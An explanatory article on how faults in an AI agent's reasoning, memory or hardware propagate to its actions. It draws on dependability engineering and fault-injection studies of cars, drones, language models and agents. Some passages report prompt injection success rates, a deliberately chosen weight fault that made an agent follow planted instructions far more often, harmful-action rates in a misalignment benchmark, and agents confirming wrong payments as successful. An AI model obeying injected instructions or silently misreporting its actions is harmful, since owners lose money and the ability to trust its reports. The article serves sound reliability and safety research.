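# How corruptions of intermediate reasoning propagate to an agent's final actions

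## How an agent gets from a thought to an action, and what engineers call a fault

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls a tool (such as a file reader, a search engine or a payment service), reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has nothing left to do. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Along the way, an agent writes plans, notes, reasoning and summaries of what it has read, mostly without being asked for them directly. Any of this text can contain mistakes. Sometimes a mistake doesn't affect the agent's final actions, sometimes the agent catches it, and sometimes it leads to a wrong payment or a deleted file that nobody notices at first.

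To find out which mistakes matter, researchers use fault injection, a method borrowed from hardware reliability engineering. They run the system on a task undisturbed as a reference, then repeat the task with one known fault at a chosen point and compare the two runs. Because they introduce the fault themselves, they know the cause in advance, whereas with a log of ordinary failures they would have to guess the cause from the damage.

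### Paying an invoice

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to pay the March invoice from the printer, and to ask before paying anyone more than 2,000 euros. The invoice is for 1,480 euros, with 1,200 for printing and 280 for delivery.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how such a loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a loop for handling invoices would work in much the same way. A program around the model assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the environment and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

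For the invoice, the rounds might go like this. The model writes a plan to find the invoice, check the supplier's bank details, pay, and report back. (Codex has a dedicated tool for updating such a plan.) It then consults its memory, which can be as simple as a file of notes from earlier sessions, and finds the printer's account number. It calls the file reader, and the text of the invoice is added to the prompt as a tool result. The model then reasons that the total of 1,480 euros is below the limit and the account number matches, so the payment can go ahead. Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for reasoning that a model writes out before its answer or action. The action here is a call to the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The tool returns a confirmation, and the model tells the owner in a final message that the payment went through.

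The stages of the loop are planning, memory, tool result, reasoning and action. They overlap, because the model receives everything as one long prompt and an agent may revise its plan or reason again after every tool call. An experimenter can still intervene at each stage.

How much harm a mistake can do depends a lot on what stays in the prompt. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one as an exact prefix, which Bolin explains saves computation. A mistake and the invoice that contradicts it therefore both stay in the prompt until the conversation grows too long and the program replaces it with a much shorter substitute, a step known as compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later. If the summary keeps "printer, 1,430 euros due" and drops the text of the invoice, the agent can find the mistake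 only by opening the file again.

An agent's report of an action is also distinct from the action itself. In Codex, every turn ends with a message to the user, but Bolin points out that the main product is often the code the agent changed on the machine. Likewise, when a model generates the sentence "I have paid the invoice", the owner has to check the bank statement to learn whether the right sum left the account.

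### One wrong digit

After the agent reads the invoice correctly, an experimenter changes 1,480 to 1,430 in its reasoning step and lets the run continue.

The agent may still pay 1,480. When the model fills in the payment call, it can take the amount from the invoice text, which is still in the prompt, and ignore the bad figure without comment. This is called bypass. In repair, the model writes that 1,200 plus 280 makes 1,480, so the figure above must be a slip, and pays the right sum. Both are forms of masking, in which a fault occurs but the result is correct, and the bank statement looks the same either way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the agent, because repair involved some kind of check that might work again on another error, while bypass may have happened only because the agent didn't use the faulty line.

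If the error isn't masked, the task fails, and it matters whether anyone can tell. Suppose the payment service checks each amount against the firm's list of open invoices. It rejects 1,430 euros, and the agent reports that the payment did not go through. This is a flagged failure, because the owner knows that the printer is still unpaid. Without such a check, the 1,430 euros leave the account, the service returns an ordinary confirmation, and the owner reads that the payment went through. This is a silent failure, and nothing in the run's log looks odd, which is a good reason to look for such cases by experiment.

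Which digit is corrupted also matters. If 1,480 becomes 7,480, the amount exceeds the owner's limit, so the agent should stop and ask. A wrong digit in the account number would probably be caught too, because international bank account numbers include two check digits that expose any single-digit error. A smaller error that keeps the amount under the limit goes through, so the size of a corruption is a poor guide to its effect.

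The short payment is hardly unsafe, because an unsafe action does harm or breaks a stated limit, and here the printer sends a reminder for 50 euros. The payment would be unsafe if the invoice were for 2,480 euros and the altered digit were in the agent's note of the owner's limit, changing 2,000 to 3,000. The agent would then complete the task by paying the correct amount to the correct supplier on time, but it would break the one rule the owner set. In the reference run, the agent would have stopped to ask for permission, so a scorer who checks only for a payment would mark the corrupted run as a success and the sound run as unfinished.

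### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had words for most of this long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that grew out of more than twenty years of discussion among specialists in fault-tolerant computing. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

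In the invoice example, the experimenter's edit is the fault, the 1,430 in the reasoning is the error, and the short payment is the failure. Outside the laboratory, the fault might be a smudged scan or a flaw in the model, and often nobody can say for certain. The wording "adjudged or hypothesized" suits such cases because someone has to infer the cause from the damage.

The same chain repeats at every level of a system, because one component's failure is an external fault for any component that relies on it. If scanning software misreads the invoice, the software's failure is a fault for the agent, and it puts an error (the wrong total) into the agent's prompt. The agent then fails by paying too little, and that failure is a fault for the firm's bookkeeping. So the right word for the same wrong digit depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

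Avižienis and colleagues give two kinds of reason why many errors never become failures. The first concerns the system's structure, which may contain redundancy. Designers add some redundancy for protection, such as the check digits in an account number, but some is there by accident, and it is hard if not impossible to build a system without any. For example, the printer itemised the invoice for its own reasons, but an agent can use the items to recompute the total. The second concerns the system's behaviour. It may never use the part of its state that is wrong, or may overwrite that part before it does any damage. For example, an agent that takes the amount straight from the invoice does not use the wrong figure from its reasoning.

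In their account, one system trusts another to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the other's failures, though perhaps not by design. By that standard, an action stage that copies the amount from the reasoning without checking it against the invoice trusts the reasoning stage completely.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish reliability, the continuity of correct service, from safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. They say that safety can conflict with availability, which is readiness to deliver correct service. The 2,480-euro invoice is a small example, since an agent that stops to ask is safer but less available. They also recognize that a system can meet its specification and still deliver something unacceptable, in which case the fault lies in the specification, as it does in a test that specifies only "a payment reaches the printer".

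Avižienis and colleagues use two terms in ways that can confuse readers from other fields. They use "silent failure" to mean that the system delivers no service at all, and they would call a wrong payment that is confirmed as successful an "unsignaled failure". They define masking as the systematic use of redundancy to compensate for errors, so an error bypassed by luck would not obviously count as masked.

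### The share of faults that matter

Chip designers meet the question of which errors matter in an unusually clean form. An energetic particle, from a cosmic ray for instance, can flip a stored bit in a processor from 0 to 1 or back without damaging the circuit. Protecting every bit costs speed, power and chip area, so designers need to know where protection pays. For this they use the architectural vulnerability factor, the probability that a bit flip in a given structure of the processor will produce a visible error in the program's final output. The structure's failure rate is then a product:

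failure rate = raw fault rate × vulnerability factor

The raw rate comes from physics and circuit design. The factor depends on what the processor is doing with the bits.

The factor is zero for a modern processor's branch predictor and close to 100 percent for its program counter. The branch predictor records which way the program went at past forks, and the processor uses that record to predict the next direction and start work on that branch early. A flipped bit there can at worst cause a bad prediction, after which the processor throws away the work and takes the other branch. The program loses a little time, but its output is still right. The program counter holds the address of the next instruction, so a flipped bit there makes the processor execute the wrong instruction, which almost certainly ruins the result.

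Most structures fall somewhere between, because they hold needed bits only part of the time. If a storage cell holds a needed bit for three million of a program's ten million cycles, a particle that strikes the cell at a random moment has a 30 percent chance of hitting that bit while it is needed, so the cell's factor is 30 percent. Designers can calculate this factor by tracking the needed bits through a simulated run, or they can inject bit flips and count how many spoil the output.

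Deciding what to protect requires both the flip rate and the factor. Suppose one structure suffers 100 bit flips per billion hours and has a factor of 10 percent, while another suffers 20 flips and has a factor of 90 percent. The first contributes 10 failures per billion hours and the second contributes 18, although it is hit a fifth as often. If the second suffered only 2 flips per billion hours, it would contribute 1.8 failures and hardly be worth protecting. For an agent, the corresponding factor is the share of faults in a given stage that end as visible failures.

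The factor depends on what counts as visible output. An intermediate value that no user sees doesn't count, but if a programmer inspects it in a debugger, it becomes an output and flips in it start to matter. A circuit that can detect a flipped bit but can't restore it leaves the number of failures about the same, but it turns silent corruption into an error that the machine reports. The payment service that rejects 1,430 euros does the same for the invoice.

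### Passing an error along

The vulnerability factor runs from a fault inside one part all the way to the end of the program. In a system of linked components it also helps to know what each link does with the errors that reach it. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software* (2001), define error permeability for this purpose. For one input and one output of a software module it is a conditional probability:

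P = Pr(error at the output | error at the input)

The measure is conditional on an error reaching the module, so it does not depend on how often errors arrive, though it does depend on the module's workload and the type of error. Hiller and colleagues note that even when permeability is zero, an error may have left something wrong in the module's internal state. For example, an agent might pay the correct 1,480 euros but record 1,430 in its notes, and the wrong figure could affect what it does in April.

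To estimate the measure, experimenters inject errors into an input, count the runs whose output differs from that of an undisturbed reference run (engineers often call this a "golden run"), and divide by the number of injections. Hiller and colleagues did this with the control software of a system that stops aircraft on short runways by braking a cable. They flipped each of the 16 bits of an input signal at ten different moments in 25 simulated landings, making 4,000 injections per signal. They counted any difference from the reference run as an error, which was fair because the whole setup ran in simulated time. But a language model samples its words, so two undisturbed runs of an agent may well differ in wording, and an experimenter has to compare something more stable, such as the final payment, over several reference runs.

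Permeabilities along a path multiply. If the reasoning stage of an agent passes on half of the errors that reach it, and the action stage passes on a fifth, then

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

and one error in ten at the start of the chain comes out as a wrong action. In the aircraft software, a path from the rotation sensor to the brake valve ran through four modules with measured permeabilities of 0.480, 0.477, 0.884 and 0.860. Their product is about 0.17. Every module on that path let through nearly half of its errors or more, yet by this calculation roughly five in six errors die somewhere along the way.

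Multiplying the two permeabilities assumes independence, meaning that the second stage treats the errors that the first stage lets through just as it treats the errors that experimenters injected to measure it. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose half of all errors are glaring and half are subtle. The reasoning stage stops every glaring error and passes every subtle one, so its permeability is 0.5. The action stage, tested on the same mixture, also stops every glaring error but passes 40% of the subtle ones, so its permeability is 0.2. The product is 0.1. But in the real chain only subtle errors reach the action stage, which passes 40% of them, so the true figure is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the estimate. If the action stage had instead stopped every subtle error and passed 40% of the glaring ones, its permeability would still be 0.2, but the true figure for the chain would be zero.

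The assumption fits agents even less well, because a stage can receive input from more than the stage just before it. The action stage has the plan and the invoice in its prompt as well as the reasoning, so both wrong and correct figures can bypass a stage. In *EPIC* (2004), an extended version of their method, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri combine the products for several parallel paths into one number. They concede that the paths are rarely independent, so they use the number to rank signals rather than as a probability. They also caution that the errors most likely to propagate are not always the most damaging.

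Their calculation leaves out errors that leave the system, disturb its surroundings and return through the sensors. This omission may matter little for a heavy aircraft on a cable, because minor disturbances hardly change its motion. In an agent's loop, however, errors normally take this route. The payment goes out, the new balance comes back as a tool result, and the next round of reasoning starts from it.

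## Random bit flips in vehicles, language models and agents

A self-driving car runs the same kind of loop as an agent. Its software uses sensor data to work out what is around the car (perception), chooses a path (planning), and sets the throttle, brake and steering (control). It repeats these steps several times a second, with new sensor data as the car moves. Engineers injected faults into such loops years before anyone tried it on language-model agents, and at first almost none of the faults did any harm.

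### Cars and drones

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in simulators. Their tool, DriveFI, could flip bits in the graphics processor (GPU) that does much of the arithmetic. It could also overwrite the output of a single software module, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or left its lane.

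In 2,400 runs with random GPU bit flips, 1.9% of the flips changed a command to the throttle, brake or steering, and 7.35% crashed or froze the software. None of the flips caused a hazard, and neither did any random corruption of a single module output. Jha and colleagues explain this partly by the software recomputing everything from fresh sensor data before a bad value can have much effect. The modules also smooth out errors, because perception combines several sensors and tracks each object over time, and control prevents sudden changes. Finally, on most stretches of road, the vehicle has nothing to hit during a brief error.

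To find the exceptions, they looked for moments when the car had little room to spare. They defined a safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. Simulating all 41 types of fault at each of 2,400 moments in one driving scenario would have taken 615 days. Instead, they trained a statistical model (a Bayesian network) of how values pass between the modules, and used it to predict the margin after each fault. In under four hours it picked out 561 faults across three scenarios, and 460 of those caused a hazard when simulated. The 460 fell in just 68 of 7,200 moments. Typical ones were the instant when the software first registered a pedestrian and the instant when the car began to brake.

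Jha and colleagues found that the most dangerous module differed depending on whether they measured average effect or worst case. In one set of runs, they held faults for 10 to 100 frames in a row and counted how often the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the middle of its lane, than in any reference run. For Apollo, this "module vulnerability factor" was 46% for the steering angle, 43% for lane classification, 10% for obstacle classification and 7% for the throttle. In DriveAV, lane classification was not among the vulnerable outputs. They attributed this partly to a separate network that detects drivable road. By worst case, however, the throttle ranked first, with 24% of the 561 critical faults.

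Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MAVFI*, ran similar experiments on simulated drones, with one flipped bit per flight and 100 flights per software component. Flips in perception generally had the least effect. The drone's map marks each small cube of space as free or occupied, and if a flip changes one occupied cube to free, the neighbouring cubes still show the obstacle. Flips in the collision check, which is also part of perception, had more effect because a false alarm there can trigger replanning or a collision. Flips in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57.3% and lowered the success rate by up to 8%, which is a handful of flights at this sample size. With faults spread over all three stages, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 75.3% among dense obstacles, but only from 100% to 97.3% over an open farm.

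*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that random bit flips did more harm in the planner of an agent that plays the video game Minecraft than in its controller, although the drone results might suggest that faults do more harm the closer they are to the motors. The planner is a language model that splits a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks, and the controller is a smaller model that then chooses each movement. Xie and colleagues flipped bits in the arithmetic of one model or the other at increasing rates. Success collapsed when about two in every hundred million bits were wrong in the planner, but only when about one in ten thousand were wrong in the controller, a rate 5,000 times as high.

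They explain the gap partly by how often each model runs. A bad movement lasts one step and the next call can compensate for it, but a bad plan can misdirect hundreds of steps because the system calls the planner again only if a subtask is still unfinished after 600 steps. The planner is also a different kind of network, in which some internal values are far larger than the rest, which makes the rescaling step that follows easy to disrupt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the planner's place in the loop from the effect of its design. Still, the first explanation would apply to an agent that writes a plan once and keeps it in its prompt.

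### What one flipped bit does to a language model

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in individual GPU instructions while six small language models were running, with 4,000 runs per model. On average, one flip produced an abnormal result in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. That looks like a steep escalation, but it is almost exactly what eight independent chances would give:

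1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.86

These averages therefore show no sign that the flips make each other's effects worse. Most of the abnormal results were crashes, typically because a flip had corrupted a memory address. A crash at least alerts the agent's owner to the failure. Silent corruption, which Chai and colleagues define as any change in the output text without a warning, grew much more slowly with the number of flips. They suggest that crashes cut short many runs that would otherwise have ended in a wrong answer.

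Nearly four in five single flips changed nothing, and the way computers store numbers explains much of this. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and ten for the digits. If a model weight is 0.02, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.000015, less than a tenth of a percent. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, to give about 1,311, and none of the other fifteen bits can do damage on that scale.

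Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, used their injection tool, LLMFI, to measure how the effect of a bit flip depends on its position. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% on a set of yes/no questions without injected flips. Flips in the top exponent bit cut its accuracy to 62.79%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%.

In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) found an even sharper divide in a medical model that they ran with 32-bit integer sums. In 258 trials, flips in the lower 24 bits never changed a word of the output. Flips in the top eight bits changed the text in 84.9% of trials but turned a right exam answer into a wrong one in only 5.8%. As with the processor in the previous section, the vulnerability factor depends on what counts as output. An agent reads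 its own earlier text before it acts, so changes to the text may affect it more than the 5.8% figure suggests.

Later computation also hides errors. Each layer of a model adds its result to a running total and rescales it, so a moderate error can shrink relative to everything else. If the model always picks the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score, an error that doesn't change which token scores highest has no effect on that step. Some errors are in parts of the model that a task never uses. Huang and colleagues found that weight flips did less damage in a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token.

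If later layers dilute errors, faults near the end should do the most harm. Huang and colleagues found lower accuracy when they corrupted the last three or four layers, though the difference was only a point or two on one set of science questions. Chai and colleagues found that the final output layer was the most vulnerable in all six models. But they also found that early layers were very fragile in some models, with an error rate of nearly 30% for the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Although an early error passes through more layers that can dilute it, it can also corrupt more of the computation.

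### When the flip happens

Huang and colleagues' main result is that a fault's effect depends on when it occurs. They tested three models on 13 tasks and divided the process of answering into three phases: reading the prompt, generating the first token, and generating the rest. On the yes/no questions, a fault in a calculation lowered average accuracy from 83.71% to 79.47% if it occurred while the model was generating the first token, and had no effect if it occurred later.

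Much of this follows from the test format, because when the first token is the answer, a later fault can't change it. When the models had to write a whole program, a calculation fault at the first token lowered average accuracy from 42.43% to 38.48%, and a fault at a random later step lowered it to 41.99%. The later faults sometimes landed past the point where a short answer would have ended, so these results probably understate their effect.

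An experiment on a single maths problem is more suggestive for agents. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the model's written solution. At most steps the faults had almost no effect on accuracy, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that these fragile points are tokens the argument depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation, whereas a corrupted "the" hardly matters. That would match the invoice, where the agent could do without a connecting word but needed every digit of the amount.

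A fault in a stored weight also lasts longer than a fault in a single calculation. It distorts every step that uses the weight, while a calculation fault directly affects only one step, and the model may continue normally if the next token is correct. On one set of programming problems, average accuracy was 40.18% with calculation faults during prompt reading and 38.23% with weight faults. The gap is small for a single answer, but an agent may use the same weights in dozens of turns.

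The rate of bit flips affects the kind of mistake a model makes. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) corrupted model weights at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand. At low rates, the faulty answers were mostly fluent text with flawed logic. On maths problems, higher rates led to mixed languages and answers that stopped too early, and still higher rates produced strings of meaningless tokens. On programming tasks, the output abruptly turned into meaningless tokens once the rate passed one in a billion.

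The low end of the range is realistic for data centres. Wen and colleagues cite rates of one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion for memory with error correction. A model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so even the higher rate would flip only about one bit in the whole model. At the lower rate, most copies would contain no flips, and some of the flawed reasoning would probably have occurred without them. Chai and colleagues saw mainly crashes because flips in GPU instructions can corrupt memory addresses, while flips in weights can only change numbers.

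### Two flipped bits in an agent

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (October 2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues followed weight faults through complete agent runs. For each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left everything else, including the tools, intact. They used two bits because common error-correcting memory repairs a single flip. The study covers 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, with 8 to 13 undisturbed runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones per task.

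The tasks come from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model must produce smart-home commands in a single turn. In AgentDojo, an agent has tools to use over several turns, and some of the text it reads contains planted hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In Agentic Misalignment, a model is placed in scenarios where it could choose a harmful action. The main model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and Rubey and colleagues added Qwen3.8-27B and IBM's Granite4.1-30B to see whether the results depended on the model.

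In a car, perception and control are separate programs, but the agent in this study uses the same weights to produce the plan, the reasoning and the tool call, so a bad weight is present at every stage. The study can therefore show how a damaged agent behaves, but it can't rank the stages by their effect on its behavior.

Rubey and colleagues could measure recovery only on AgentDojo, where an agent gets further turns after a mistake. They tracked two kinds of error: "token storms", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches the turn's length limit, and malformed tool calls, which request a tool in a form the program can't use. They counted a recovery when the agent still completed the user's task.

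| Model | Token storms | Recovered | Malformed calls | Recovered | Task success, undisturbed → faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0% → 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0% → 28.4% |

No agent recovered from a token storm, but none had a second try, because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A second try might have failed too, since the bad weight would still have been in place.

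After a malformed call, the agents got another turn, and some used it to repair the error. An agent might see that the change it wanted had not happened and issue a corrected call, or compare its call with the tool's specification and fix the mismatch. Recovery rates ranged from 3.3% to 25.9%, but even undisturbed agents completed only 32% to 56% of these tasks. After a malformed call, Qwen3.6 succeeded at a little under half its normal rate, and Granite at about a tenth.

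Rubey and colleagues describe the malformed-call figures as shares of all tool calls in the text, but as shares of all faulty runs in the table. The table's description is inconsistent with the results for Qwen3.8. If 61.4% of runs contained a malformed call and 25.9% of those succeeded, they would contribute 15.9 percentage points of success. Even if every other run succeeded, the total would be 54.5%, below the reported success rate of 57.0%. Unless these percentages cover different runs, the malformed-call figures are probably shares of tool calls.

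There is also no malformed-call rate for runs without faults, so we can't tell how many of these calls the faults caused. Qwen3.8 completed more tasks with faults than without them, which would be odd if the faults had spoiled most of its calls. It may often produce malformed calls in this test even without faults.

The faults also made runs longer. On HomeBench, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Output grew by 31.7% on Agentic Misalignment, by 5.6% on AgentDojo, where token storms often ended runs early, and by 38.0% across all three. Rubey and colleagues attribute the increase to recovery, but runs with token storms account for 96% of the extra tokens, and on AgentDojo no agent recovered from one. The remaining 4% amounts to about 1.5% of normal output, so on these figures recovery uses few extra tokens.

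After a few of the faults, the agent still wrote fluently and formatted its tool calls correctly but took the wrong actions. Rubey and colleagues show examples in which it misread a number, updated a transaction without justification, or escalated a matter to the wrong place. A program that checks only the form of a call would accept all of these, so they can easily become silent failures, which an owner would find hardest to spot. Rubey and colleagues don't say how common these failures were and leave that question for further work.

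### Safety on average and in one bad case

On AgentDojo, bit flips had almost no average effect on safety. The share of prompt injections that succeeded went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite. Rubey and colleagues used only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task and encountered the hostile instruction, so that broken runs would not distort the comparison. These averages therefore describe damaged agents that still appear to work.

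They then took one fault that had let an attack through and ran the same damaged copy of Qwen3.6 on all the AgentDojo tasks. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% on the tasks set in the messaging service Slack. Ordinary task success went from 56.0% to 58.0%, so an owner who monitored only task success would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Rubey and colleagues deliberately chose this fault as a worst case, and nobody knows how many weights could have the same effect. The gap between random and chosen faults can be far wider in robots. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), three selected flips cut a robot-control model's success rate from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips were harmless.

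With faults, the rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8 and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite. Rubey and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the scenario, but they give no confidence intervals, and chance could explain much of it. All the rates without faults are multiples of one eighteenth, as they would be if each model had 18 runs without faults. In that case, 5.6% is a single harmful run, and Qwen3.6's 33.3% is six, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 56%. That range includes the 42.2% measured with faults. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

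## Wrong steps inserted into a model's written reasoning

Researchers test the effect of a particular wrong number by typing it into the model's chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. They can't choose the error this way with a bit flip, which may produce a wrong number, a repeated token or no change in the text.

### One altered number

The experiment starts with a problem that the model has solved correctly in writing. The researcher alters one step of the solution, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from the altered text as if the model had written it. The researcher then compares the new answer with the original to see whether the error changed it.

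In an example adapted from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), a girl has 5 apples, buys 3 more and sells them all for 2 euros each. The model writes "She buys 3 more apples, so she has 5 + 3 = 8", and then "8 × 2 = 16 euros". The researcher changes the first step to "She buys 7 more apples, so she has 5 + 7 = 12" and deletes the second step.

The model bypasses the error if it continues with "8 × 2 = 16 euros" and never mentions the 7 or the 12. It repairs the error if it writes "Wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and recalculates the total as 16. The error propagates if the model writes "12 × 2 = 24 euros". The sum 5 + 7 = 12 is correct in itself, so only rereading the question reveals the edit.

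Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to find out whether written reasoning contributes to a model's answer. They took chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter chat model had written for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and had a second model write a mistaken version of one sentence. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The chat model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

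Inserting a mistake into the written reasoning changed the model's answer about 52% of the time on algebra word problems and about 7% of the time on easy school science questions, averaged over the mistake's position. Mistakes had little effect on the science questions, where the model did not need the reasoning. It scored 96% on them with or without written reasoning, whereas reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%.

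### Harder tasks, more propagation

Jia and Mu ran the experiment on a much larger scale with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model of about nine billion parameters. They used problems from GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles). On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator. On the other two they used five kinds of text edit, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. They placed the edits a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through 7,691 correct solutions, which gave 21,238 continuations.

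| Outcome | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Repair | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy without edits | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

The table doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of edit type, because the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, also had a different type of edit. To separate them, Jia and Mu rewrote the text edits to assert a wrong number and tried them on GSM8K. There, 6.5% propagated, compared with 22.3% and 40.9% for text edits on the other two benchmarks. They also made number edits in a hard arithmetic task from BBH, where 64.5% propagated, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Difficulty therefore matters with either type of edit.

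Jia and Mu also fitted a regression, in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. These figures overstate the role of difficulty. On the hard arithmetic task, text edits propagated only 18.6% of the time, 46 points less than number edits. But the regression treats this task as the highest difficulty level and includes only number edits there, so it can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of edit type at that level. Number edits propagated far less often in BBH's logic and counting tasks (18.9% and 16.2%), where the rest of the solution often didn't depend on the altered number. Edits seem to propagate often only when the task is hard and later steps in the calculation depend on what was changed.

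The size of an error hardly affected how often it propagated. In the hard arithmetic task, errors that added 1 to a number propagated 68.1% of the time, and errors that doubled the number and added 3 propagated 64.5% of the time.

Jia and Mu regard the spread within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, because the format and the edits are the same in every subject. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Lucky guesses may explain part of this range. Gemma answered 36% of the four-option college mathematics questions correctly. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, it knew about 15% and guessed another 21% correctly, so nearly three fifths of the correct solutions that entered the experiment were lucky. Almost any disturbance could change a lucky answer. In psychology, where accuracy was 93%, the same calculation gives a lucky share of under 3%.

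To check that the model was using the inserted text, Jia and Mu measured what share of the words found only in the edit reappeared in the continuation. The share was higher after propagation than after bypass on all three benchmarks, but on MMLU it was 3.8% against 1.9%, which is weak evidence. Harmless edits of the same length would be a better control.

The automatic scorer may have inflated the BBH figure. Two people checked 500 of the continuations by hand. They confirmed every propagation label they checked on GSM8K and MMLU, but only 60% of a sample of 35 on BBH. In the rest, the model had given the right answer in a form the scorer didn't recognize. If that held across the benchmark, propagation on BBH would drop from 40.9% to about 25%, barely above MMLU. In a small random sample, the annotators found rates of 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH. The benchmarks rank the same way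 after these checks, but the gap between the two harder ones, MMLU and BBH, may be much smaller than in the table.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and propagated more errors on each (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%). This fits the idea that error propagation depends on how hard a task is for the particular model.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, the rates were only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to a habit of self-checking that comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns reward for correct answers. However, a reasoning model writes a long stretch of "thinking" before a shorter solution for the user, and they edited only the solution. If the thinking stayed in the prompt, the model still had an intact copy of the whole argument, which would make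 it easy to bypass the edited steps.

Later edits did less harm. Propagation fell from 33.5% for edits a quarter of the way through the reasoning to 22.5% for edits three quarters through, partly because fewer steps remained to go wrong. Reasoning models may also have settled on an answer by then. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of each possible answer after every step. The probabilities often jumped to stable values in a single step, well before the end. Stopping the models at that point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

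### Telling bypass from repair

The final answer is enough to determine whether an error propagated, but distinguishing bypass from repair requires reading the continuation. Jia and Mu used another language model as the judge for this. Suppose the model writes "8 × 2 = 16" after the altered line about 12 apples. Their main prompt told the judge to count this as repair because the model had used the right value. A stricter prompt would require some sign that the model had noticed the error.

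Jia and Mu had the judge classify the same 15,336 correct continuations under four prompts, and the share classified as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate stayed the same because they re-judged only continuations with correct answers, so its stability is not evidence that the inserted error caused the wrong answers. The human annotators mostly agreed with the strict definition and reclassified 86 of 119 supposed repairs as bypass, which means the repair rates in the table are too high.

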